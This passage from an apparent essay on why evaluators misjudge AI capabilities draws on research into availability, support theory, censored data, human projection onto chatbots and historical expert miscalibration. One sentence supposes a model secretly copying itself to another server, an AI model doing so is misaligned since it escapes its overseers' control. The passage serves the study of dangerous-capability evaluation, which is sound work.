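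Another possible reason is that the categories were ambiguous. If a car only clicks when the driver turns the key, the battery may be flat or the starter motor may be broken. A student whose tree has no branch for the starting system might remember this case but count it under the battery. Clearer categories would solve this problem.

The most worrying explanation for the evaluator is *availability*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student looking at branches for the battery, the fuel and the engine may not think of the starter motor. The evaluator's own list doesn't protect her from this, because it contains only the causes she thought of.

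Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested the three explanations separately. They varied the credibility of the tree's cover story, which should change the estimates if people rely on trust. To isolate availability, they observed which causes of a fault people came up with. They measured ambiguity by looking at how people sorted causes into categories.

People had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility. This makes it hard to dismiss the original result as deference to the experimenter. Russo and Kolzow concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity adds to the problem when a tree's designers can't remove it.

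Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people managing property on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. Kates attributed this to an inability to imagine floods that had never occurred.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of *support*, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

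P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a model fails a hacking test, and an evaluator wonders whether the test was at fault. For her, "the model lacks the ability" has a support of 6 and "something was wrong with the test" has 2 (both numbers are invented), so she gives a faulty test a probability of 2/8, or 25%.

A colleague then rewords the second possibility as "the prompt was bad, the budget was too small, the harness lost the model's reasoning, or something else was wrong with the test". The new wording covers the same cases, but its four parts remind her of problems she had not considered. Their supports are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 4. Her probability of a faulty test is now 4/10, or 40%, although she has learned nothing new about the test.

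Psychologists call this *unpacking*, and the rival explanation can be unpacked too. If the colleague breaks down "the model lacks the ability" into not knowing the security flaw, being unable to write the code, being unable to plan the attack and other shortcomings, the support for that explanation might rise from 6 to 9. The colleague's probability of a faulty test then falls to 4/13, or 31%. *Support Theory* reports experiments in which people judged a possibility more probable when it was unpacked and less probable when its rival was.

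"All other problems" is an extreme case of a packed description, and the catch-all hypothesis is packed in the same way. On the shortened trees, "all other problems" covered three more kinds of fault, but its wording was the same and brought none of them to mind.

In the original theory, the support for an explicit list of separate possibilities is the sum of the supports for its parts. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this rule in 1997 so that a list judged as a whole could have less support than the sum for its parts judged one at a time. The evaluator's four faults might then have a support of 3 instead of 4, which makes the probability of a faulty test 33%.

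The car experiments fit this later version better. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. People seem to give a cause more weight when they have to write a number for it on its own line than when it is mentioned under a heading. An evaluator who wants people to take lost reasoning seriously should therefore ask for a separate estimate of it.

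Asking for many separate estimates creates a different problem. If an evaluator compares each of ten explanations with "everything else", she groups the other nine together every time, and her ten probabilities may add up to well over 100%. *Support Theory* reports that this excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The students in the car experiments judged frequencies ("how many delays out of 100"), whereas an evaluator usually gives a probability for a single model, so the effect may be stronger for her.

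Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues reported that naming typical examples of a category didn't change its judged probability, while naming atypical ones lowered it. Their explanation was that people already think of a category in terms of its typical members, so a list of odd examples turns their attention to weaker cases. An evaluator may therefore give a lower probability to "a power cut, a corrupted disk or some other fault in the test" than to "a fault in the test", so a checklist of unusual failures could be worse than no checklist.

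### The pull of an even split

The number of items on a list can also change people's estimates, whatever the items are. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an even split over the events listed. They suggest that people typically start by giving every event the same probability, which they call an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know. As a result, the estimates depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, an effect called *partition dependence*.

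*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models this kind of judgement as a linear combination of the support for an event and a prior belief. In a simple version with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator's considered view is that there is a 20% chance the test was at fault and an 80% chance the model lacks the ability. The probabilities she states are a weighted average of this view, with a weight of 70%, and an even split, with a weight of 30%.

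If the form lists only those two options, the even split gives a faulty test 50%, and she writes down 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%, or 29%. If the form divides "the test was at fault" into five kinds of fault, five of the six options are about the test, and her total for them rises to 39%. If it instead divides "the model lacks the ability" into five kinds of inability, her probability of a faulty test falls to 19%. Whoever designs the form can move her answer by 20 percentage points without giving her any evidence.

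The same bias can give "something else" too much probability. When a list names only one explanation, an even split gives "something else" 50%, which may be far too high. Its share falls to 10% when the list names nine.

Partition dependence, at least in this simple form, can't explain all of the car results without some failure of memory. If the students had split their answers evenly, the three branches missing from a shortened tree and "all other problems" would together have received 4/7 of the delays (57%) on the full tree. "All other problems" would have received 1/4 (25%) on the shortened one, a difference of 32 points. The actual differences were 33 and 38 points, but the students were far from an even split. Those with the first shortened tree gave the battery 43%. With a weight of 30% on the even split, as in the evaluator's example, partition dependence would account for about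 10 points. Most of the rest is probably due to causes the students didn't think of, in line with Russo and Kolzow's result.

Relevant experience seems to reduce partition dependence too, though the evidence comes from choices rather than probability judgments. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that the way options were grouped affected how people divided money among beneficiaries and what they chose from a menu. The effect was weaker among people with more experience telling the options apart.

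### When a possibility gets too much probability

People can also overestimate a possibility because it is vivid. In one study from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), the researchers told people that motor accidents killed about 50,000 people a year in the United States and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The average estimate was 183 for botulism, which killed about two people a year, and about 1,500 for diabetes, which killed nearly 39,000.

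People tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. They also overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, relative to undramatic ones that kill one person at a time. Every cause was on the list, so an omission can't explain these errors.

The news may be part of the explanation. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which Barbara Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, but the papers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents. People's estimates followed the coverage closely, even after the researchers controlled for the true number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues add that the influence could also run the other way, with newspapers covering what people already think is important.

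Simply discussing a remote danger may make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues describe how scientists working on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, warned the public of hypothetical risks. At first people praised them for being responsible. Later, according to one account from 1978, the scarier scenarios got more publicity, and people discussing the dangers often forgot that they were hypothetical. This evidence is anecdotal, but availability would have this effect.

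An evaluator might make both mistakes at once. She could give too much probability to a model secretly copying itself to another server, because she can picture it in detail, and too little to a badly chosen time limit, because it is dull or missing from the list. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. The first makes her overestimate one particular ability, and the second makes her trust a failed test too much.

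### From cars to AI models

The experimenters deliberately removed large branches. The branches missing from the two student trees accounted for 39% and 53% of all delays, according to the full-tree estimates. Someone making a real list usually starts with the most important causes and leaves out smaller ones. If the missing causes account for only 2% of failures, ignoring them completely causes an error of only two percentage points. The experiments measure how poorly people notice an omission, but we can't use them to estimate how much AI evaluators' lists leave out.

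The missing causes were also familiar. Every mechanic knows that ignition systems fail. For an AI model, the missing possibility might be one that nobody has thought of. People could do even worse then, because they would have nothing to remember. But they may be more cautious about a new technology that has already surprised them than about a car.

A list of a model's abilities also differs from a fault tree because the probabilities of its items don't have to add up to 100%. A model can be good at both hacking and chemistry, so thinking of one more ability doesn't lower the probability of the others. The experiments apply more directly to a list of explanations for a failed test, as in the evaluator's examples. Even there, she has an advantage over the students, who had to answer from memory, because she can read the logs, change the harness and run the test again.

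The mechanics are the closest match to professional evaluators. They did better than the students but still estimated "all other problems" at half of what it should have been. But they had spent years finding out why particular cars wouldn't start. Evaluators often never learn whether a model that failed their test had the ability, so they have fewer chances to discover what their lists left out.

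## Experiments on missing information and on what people infer from failure

The fault-tree experiments left causes off a list, but an evaluator can also be missing facts. She may have a score without the logs behind it, or logs from only one run out of fifty. To test whether people notice such gaps, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people a hypothetical scenario, with full information for one group and about half for another. The people with half the information still tended to think they had enough to understand the situation. The researchers attribute this to people rarely stopping to consider what they may be missing.

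Trust may explain some of this, since someone who gets a short scenario from a researcher can reasonably assume that it contains what they need. But shoppers seem to behave similarly, and they have less reason to trust an advertisement. *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, cites work from the early 1990s by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and others, who found that consumers tend to neglect product attributes that nobody has mentioned. Psychologists call this *omission neglect*. For example, a shopper who reads about a camera's lens and price may rate it highly without noticing that the advertisement leaves out the battery life.

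### Asking people what they don't know

Walters and colleagues tested whether neglecting missing information makes people overconfident. They asked 134 students ten trivia questions with two possible answers each. The students gave the probability that each answer was right, and for three of the questions they listed their reasons for being more or less sure. They then rated each reason on a scale from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown).

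On those three questions, the students' confidence averaged 67.4%, and 62.2% of their answers were right, so they were overconfident by 5.2 percentage points. Students who wrote more about unknowns were less overconfident, by about 3.8 points for each step on the scale. This is only a correlation, and people who already feel unsure may be more likely to mention what they don't know.

Two further experiments tested whether thinking about unknowns lowers confidence. In one, 254 students answered eight questions with four options each. Some first had to write down two missing facts that would help them choose, a method Walters and colleagues call "consider the unknowns". For a question about which of four cars has the largest engine, a student might write "I don't know what a CX-5 is." Others used an older method, "consider the alternative", and wrote down two reasons an answer they had rejected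 might be right.

In the other experiment, 250 people from an online panel answered ten two-option questions without help and then ten more using one of the methods.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no method | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Students, alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Students, unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
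| Panel, before alternative | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
| Panel, after alternative | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |
| Panel, before unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
| Panel, after unknowns | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |

The result for the students is weaker than it looks. Listing unknowns should make people less confident without changing their answers, but lower confidence accounts for only 4.3 points of the 8-point drop in overconfidence. The other 3.7 points came from a higher share of correct answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The panel's result is clearer, because almost all of the improvement came from lower confidence. The panel always answered the unaided questions first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed. But the people who considered alternatives answered in the same order, and their confidence fell much less.

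According to the published abstract of *Known Unknowns*, considering the unknowns is more effective than considering the alternative. That is a fair claim about lowering confidence, at least in the panel. But the methods' effects on overconfidence, which matters more, did not differ significantly in either experiment.

In the panel, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on topics where people had been overconfident, such as the calories in food. It made almost no difference on topics where they had been well calibrated or underconfident. This is encouraging, because a method that made everyone less confident would worsen the judgments of people who were already well calibrated. However, the test comparing the two effects just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063).

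The method also can't help with an unknown that the judge wouldn't recognise. Walters and colleagues give the example of estimating whether a country has nuclear weapons. A prompt to list missing information can remind an analyst to ask whether the country has enriched uranium, but only if she already knows that such weapons need it.

When a model fails a capability test, considering the unknowns should usually raise the estimate of hidden ability. An evaluator who is 95% sure that a model lacks an ability might write down that she hasn't tried a larger budget, and drop to 85%. This is an improvement only if such models have the ability often enough. After a pass, writing down unknowns could make her less sure that the model has the ability, because she may not know whether the answers had leaked. Since the method reduces certainty in both directions, its success is evidence that people neglect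 unknowns, but not that they underestimate capabilities in particular.

### Scores that stop at a cap

People also neglect what lies beyond a cap, so they tend to underestimate it. Suppose a shop stocks 100 newspapers. If 80 customers want one, the shop records 80 sales, but if 130 want one, it records only 100. Statisticians call such records *censored*. In four studies, Feiler, Tong and Larrick (2013), in *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, found that people rely too heavily on censored records and misjudge the true values, an error they call the *censorship bias*. Feiler's dissertation, *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* (2012), describes experiments of this kind in detail and adds several about judging workers.

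In one experiment, 108 students watched a newspaper company's sales over 30 periods and estimated the average demand. They could see when the paper had sold out, and they knew that demand followed a bell curve and how wide the curve was. The true average was 575.

For some students, the company's stock also averaged 575, so it sold out about half the time. Half of a bell curve lies above its average, so a company that sells out half the time must be stocking roughly the average demand. These students could have given the stock level as their answer, but their estimates averaged only 548. For others, the stock averaged 507, and their estimates averaged 530. Their recorded sales would have averaged about 493, so they knew to adjust upward but made less than half of the necessary correction. A standard statistical formula applied to the same records gave estimates that did not differ significantly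 from the true average.

Feiler's experiments on workers are closer to capability testing. He timed 20 people on word-search puzzles in sets of five and asked 48 others to judge each worker's average time per set. Some judges saw the exact time for every set. The rest saw exact times only for sets that took longer than a deadline, which Feiler fixed at each worker's own average. For faster sets, they saw only that the worker had finished by the deadline.

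The judges who saw every time were off by 0.1 seconds on average, when a set typically took 84 seconds. Those who saw the deadline overestimated the time by 9 seconds, even though the instructions had warned them not to just average the times they could see. They overestimated erratic workers' times by 11.2 seconds, compared with 6.7 for steady workers. The deadline hid an erratic worker's best performances while showing the worst ones in full.

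In another experiment, 22 people judged three workers who each got 66 tasks a day. Without that limit, the workers could have completed an average of 62, 66 and 70 tasks. The estimates averaged about 60.7, 63.7 and 66.8, so the judges underestimated the best worker the most. They also underestimated the gap between the best and worst workers, putting it at about 6 tasks instead of 8.

A benchmark has a similar cap when it runs out of hard tasks. If two models solve nearly every task, their scores can't show how much more either could do. Feiler's results suggest that people will guess the models are better than their scores indicate, but not by enough, and will underestimate the gap between a good model and an excellent one.

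A spending limit can have the same effect. In Feiler's fishing game, players drew fish from a pond without knowing how many it held. Each red fish earned five cents, but one blue fish wiped out that trip's earnings. Players could stop at any time and keep the money. Those who never learned how much longer they could have gone on estimated that the pond held 19.2 fish, while those who did learn this estimated 25.1. The true number was 24. An evaluator who stops every run at ten dollars is in the first group's position, because she sees the runs that failed early but not how far the others would have got.

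The comparison with AI testing is inexact because Feiler's participants could see which records had reached the cap. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness held the score down, but the results looked like ordinary failures. If people correct too little for a cap they can see, they will probably do worse with one they can't. *A Behavioral Remedy for the Censorship Bias* (Tong, Feiler and Larrick, 2018) presents a simple remedy for managers who estimate demand, but a remedy that relies on knowing about the cap won't help an evaluator who doesn't know there is one.

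Tests can also have a floor. If a suite contains no easy tasks, a weak model and a very weak one may both score zero. Feiler expects the bias to be symmetric. If it is, people will overestimate the weakest models for the same reason they underestimate the strongest.

### What people infer from an AI's failures

Most tests have neither problem, and a model passes some tasks and fails others. People then have to judge from these results how the model would do on tasks nobody has tried. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024, revised February 2025), Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people treat an AI model as they would a person and assume that what is hard for people is hard for the model. They call this *human projection*.

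The assumption is sensible for people. Suppose an able student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20% (these numbers are invented). A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be either, then sees the student fail an easy problem. Able students do this 2% of the time and weak ones 20%, so the chance that the student is able falls from 50% to 9%. Failing a hard problem would have lowered it only to 33%. But if an AI model's failures are unrelated to what people find hard, an easy failure is no more informative than a hard one.

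Dreyfuss and Raux found such a case by giving 414 school mathematics problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It solved 82% of them and missed about a fifth of both the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard. They then asked 911 people to solve some of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right.

People overestimated ChatGPT on problems that people find easy and underestimated it on problems they find hard. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when the true figure was around 80% for both. Because these errors offset each other, the estimates averaged 80%, almost exactly the true rate, and people would look well calibrated from the average alone.

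People also learned from ChatGPT's results as if it were a student. They raised their estimate for another problem more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered it more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one. Difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure. For each additional 10 percentage points of people who got the problem wrong, the rise after a success was 1.6 points larger and the fall after a failure was 0.8 points smaller.

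Someone who judges a model's ability by how hard people find a task could easily be misled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the puzzle games. People find the games fairly easy, so the score would look like strong evidence of low ability in general, even in mathematics.

Outside the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux tested how about 900 current or expecting parents reacted to mistakes by a real parenting-advice chatbot. All the parents saw answers that other parents had rated as useless, but some saw mistakes a person might make and others saw stranger ones. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. The stranger mistakes lowered parents' estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the human ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting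 articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the stranger mistakes probably led some parents to underestimate it.

Projection can also make people trust a model too much. In another experiment, people repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to a human or an AI and saw the results. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best choice was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when it was a plain "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates on the problems to make overuse as likely as possible, so the results don't show how common overuse is elsewhere.

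Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a wider range of subjects. They collected 18,972 examples in which a person estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict when people would, and it gave an average probability of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

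This doesn't necessarily mean that people overreact to failure, because someone who expects a model to be right should learn more from a mistake than from another correct answer. In fact, when Vafa and colleagues compared the predicted beliefs with the answers of eight models, they found that the beliefs were overconfident about the largest ones. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's beliefs best when mistakes and missed opportunities mattered equally, but worst when a user needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model.

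That reversal reflects small differences in scores. At the 99% level, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score at that level depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and these figures imply that people would give either model slightly more than a 60% chance of getting such questions right. It therefore seems safer to conclude that people trust both models too much than that they trust GPT-4 more.

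People may make both kinds of error because they expect a model's abilities to rise and fall together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected the different abilities of AI agents to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. They also tended to overestimate the agents' performance relative to their own. Someone who expects abilities to be correlated will underestimate a model's best abilities after seeing it fail and overestimate its worst ones after seeing it succeed.

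A more recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that every failure on an easy task badly damages people's opinion of a model. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI to draw diagrams and deliberately introduced errors into its output. More errors made people use it less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured whether people kept using the AI, not what they believed about it, and could have missed a small effect.

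### When a rational person would look miscalibrated

Psychologists often treat poor calibration as a sign of poor reasoning. The philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes this inference in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020). He points out that calibration studies measure how confident people are and how often they are right, but not how confident they should have been given their evidence.

Suppose an urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 100 times. Before the draw, a perfectly rational person would give each toss a 60% chance of landing heads. But all 100 tosses will land the same way, so that person is certain to look badly miscalibrated. The evaluator whose ten forecasts all depended on one harness setting had the same problem.

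The choice of questions can also make rational people look miscalibrated. Suppose someone is 70% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right. If a researcher happens to use 50 of those questions, and the person got only 25 of them right, she looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. She got 45 of the other 50 right, so on those she looks underconfident by 20 points. People tend to look overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*. Dorst argues that we should expect versions of it from rational people.

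This objection could explain much of the 23.5 points of overconfidence among the students in Walters and colleagues' experiment, who all answered the same eight questions. For the panel, the researchers drew questions at random from a pool of 778,169, partly to address this problem, and overconfidence was about 5 points. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of options, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole difference.

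But the objection doesn't explain why confidence fell when people listed unknowns. They had received no new facts about the questions, so if they had already allowed properly for what they didn't know, writing it down should not have made them systematically less sure. Some may have guessed that the researchers wanted lower numbers, but that wouldn't easily explain why the drop seemed to occur mainly where people had been overconfident. The objection doesn't undermine the fault-tree results either, because they came from comparing groups who saw different lists, not from comparing confidence with accuracy.

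The censorship bias is even harder to explain away. Feiler's students had enough information to get the right answer, and the judges who saw uncensored times got it almost exactly right. The students in the newspaper experiment also knew that average demand was equally likely to be anywhere between 400 and 800. If they had relied on the midpoint of that range, 600, their estimates should have been too high instead of too low.

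Dorst's objection has more force for human projection. People in 2023 had little reason to know that a chatbot's mistakes in mathematics were unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans, and they could reasonably guess that hard problems would be harder for it too. But the hard-easy effect can't explain their errors, because it makes estimates vary too little with difficulty. People's estimates for other people showed that pattern, while their estimates for ChatGPT varied too much.

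A reasonable guess that underestimates a dangerous ability is still wrong, and the ability is no less dangerous. Dorst's objection matters more for how the evaluator should correct the error. If she assumed that tasks harder for people would also be harder for the model, she needs results from many kinds of tasks to learn where the model is strong. If she had all the scores but corrected too little for a cap, more scores from the same test won't help unless she also changes how she interprets them.

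## Historical records from physics, engineering and intelligence

Most of the people in those experiments were students or online volunteers answering questions that a researcher had chosen. Physicists, weapons designers and intelligence analysts make estimates for a living. The correct answer sometimes becomes known years later, so we can check their recorded estimates against it.

Such estimates can fail in two ways. A range can be too narrow, so that the truth often falls outside it, or it can be too high or too low, so that the truth usually falls on the same side of it. Suppose a forecaster says that a bridge will cost between $90 million and $110 million. If similar bridges cost anywhere from $50 million to $150 million, her range is too narrow. If nearly all of them cost more than $110 million, it is also too low. Alfour's claim that people underestimate overhangs concerns the direction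 of their errors, but most of the systematic evidence from history concerns whether ranges are wide enough.

### Error bars in physics and medicine

Physicists usually report a measurement with a standard uncertainty, such as 20 ± 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the measured value about 68% of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. The uncertainty has to cover both chance variation, which shrinks as the physicist averages more readings, and systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, which don't shrink. Nobody can calculate the size of an error they don't know about, so part of the reported uncertainty is a judgment.

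Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared past values of fundamental constants with later, better ones. The reported uncertainties were consistently too small, much as people are overconfident in laboratory experiments. Errors so large that they should have occurred in only 2% of cases occurred in 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the rate of such errors ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

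Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He usually had no true value to check them against, so he compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined uncertainty. If one laboratory reports 20 ± 3 and another 30 ± 4, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the two results are two standard uncertainties apart. This table gives the share of pairs that were further apart than a given number of standard uncertainties:

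| Measurements | More than 1 | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Stable particles | 31% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| All particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |

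The problem is clearest for the stable particles, where small disagreements were about as common as expected but disagreements of more than five standard uncertainties were about 12,000 times too common. The physicists had estimated the ordinary errors well but missed the rare large ones. In medicine and in nuclear and particle physics, a range would have to be about twice as wide as the bell curve implies to contain 95% of the differences. For the physical constants it would have to be almost four times as wide, but that figure comes from only seven quantities, and Newton's gravitational constant seems to account for part of it.

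Bailey attributes many large errors to mistakes and to unknown unknowns. One of his examples is LEP, a particle collider where physicists were measuring the mass of the Z boson. For the first five years, nobody considered that local trains might affect the measurement. Better monitoring then showed unexpected changes in the collider's magnetic field, and after a long investigation the physicists traced them to current leaking from an electric railway and flowing through the machine's vacuum pipe.

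Physicists look hard for such errors by repeating a measurement at different times, with different instruments and under different assumptions. But they can't replace the apparatus, the method, the theory and the researchers all at once, so an error common to every version can go undetected. The ten capability tests that all used one harness have the same weakness.

Disagreement was most common when many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Physicists who publish in the usual way know both, and their results agree better when published around the same time than when published years apart. Shared methods or expectations probably pull results from the same period together, making them look more accurate than they are. Experience can help, though perhaps only on familiar work. The six national laboratories with the most practice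 had far fewer large disagreements than others when comparing physical standards such as length and mass, but not when measuring things like the amount of mercury in salmon.

A benchmark score also has both kinds of error. If a model passes 13% of 400 independent tasks, the standard uncertainty from chance is about 1.7 percentage points, and running more tasks would reduce it. OpenAI's two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points. Running thousands more tasks in the old harness would have made the lower score more precise but no closer to what the model could do.

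One remedy is to widen current uncertainty ranges according to the size of past errors. Shlyakhter (1994) did this with repeated physical measurements, national population projections and projections for the American energy sector. He described the chance of a large error with an exponential curve, which falls more slowly than a bell curve. In a simple version, an error of more than three standard uncertainties has a 5% chance, compared with 0.3% under a bell curve. Bailey's largest disagreements were even more common than this curve predicts. Evaluators could use the elicitation gaps of earlier models in the same way, but only if they had recorded their estimates before anyone found the gaps.

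These studies are good evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow. They don't show that experts' estimates are too low, because an error counts the same whether the estimate was too high or too low.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed nearby islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation.

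The usual explanation involves the bomb's fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuses most readily with tritium, an even heavier form, and the bomb made its tritium as it exploded. A neutron that hits lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium. Only about 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. But a fast neutron can also split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6.

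If this explanation were true, Castle Bravo would be an ideal example of people treating an unmeasured property as if it were absent. The part about the measurements is true. One of the first papers to report tritium from lithium-7 came out on the day of the test. Its figure for how readily the reaction happens was about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can occur. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's.

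However, Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, where recent calculations with modern software found that lithium-7 had not contributed very much to the yield. This surprised them because the explanation appears even in the laboratory's own documents, so they asked colleagues at Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, to check. Livermore's software gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick don't publish the figures, so outsiders have to trust the two laboratories, but neither has an obvious reason to reject the explanation and leave the question open.

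They suspect that something else in the original calculations was wrong, perhaps the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but think the real reason may never be fully known. The calculation was faulty in some way, and Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later proposed a formula for the possibility of such faults.

A wrong input causes a wrong prediction only if the prediction depends heavily on that input. The lithium story was easy to believe because a bomb was more than twice as powerful as expected, and within months physicists learned that a reaction in its fuel was over six times as likely as they had thought. But those facts alone don't show that one error caused the other. An evaluator who finds a flaw in her harness after a surprising result should not assume that the flaw caused it. Unlike the bomb's designers, she can easily fix the flaw and run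 the test again.

### The Soviet bomb and the missing uranium

American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb are better evidence of people treating what they had not seen as absent. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these estimates through the archives of the CIA office responsible for them.

In October 1946, the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, it doubted that the Soviets could produce one before 1953 and was almost certain they couldn't before 1951. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was remotely possible and mid-1953 as the most probable. The State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed. The office repeated these dates on 24 August 1949. Five days later,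 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, almost four years before the most probable date and about ten months before the earliest possible one.

Three years of work had made the estimate more precise but less accurate, mainly because the analysts treated the known uranium deposits as the limit on the Soviet programme. The United States and its allies controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, and pre-war geological surveys showed little of it in the Soviet Union. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

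They did have indirect evidence. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed some of the Bitterfeld calcium going to a uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures. With that much calcium, the Soviets could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

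At that rate, the Soviets would have used up their estimated reserve of 2,200 tons in about three years. A report of June 1947 concluded that a programme on the scale the calcium implied was impossible with so little uranium, rather than that analysts had underestimated the reserve. The report put the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb at January 1950, four months after the actual test, even if Soviet progress matched the wartime American project. By mid-1948, the CIA had accepted that its figures for Soviet uranium were too low, but it only raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could build and did not change the date.

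Steury mentions other possible reasons for the failure. Many of the analysts were scientists who trusted survey data over a secret source, and the office devoted none of its roughly 80 estimates to the Soviet bomb. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had spies and German scientists and knew that a bomb could work. But it was the mistake about uranium that made the other evidence seem unimportant. British intelligence made the same mistake and forecast a bomb by January 1951.

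The analysts had called their first estimate educated guesswork, but they kept using the missing uranium as a firm limit. This suggests that a general warning about uncertainty does little good if nobody applies it to the most important assumption.

### Analysts who stopped at the evidence

In 1998, a commission created by Congress found a similar habit among analysts of foreign missiles. Its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, was already warning about unknown unknowns. In a letter on intelligence methods, the Rumsfeld Commission (1999) complained that in many cases analysts were "unwilling to make estimates that extended beyond the hard evidence they had in hand". They therefore had no alternative hypotheses to test.

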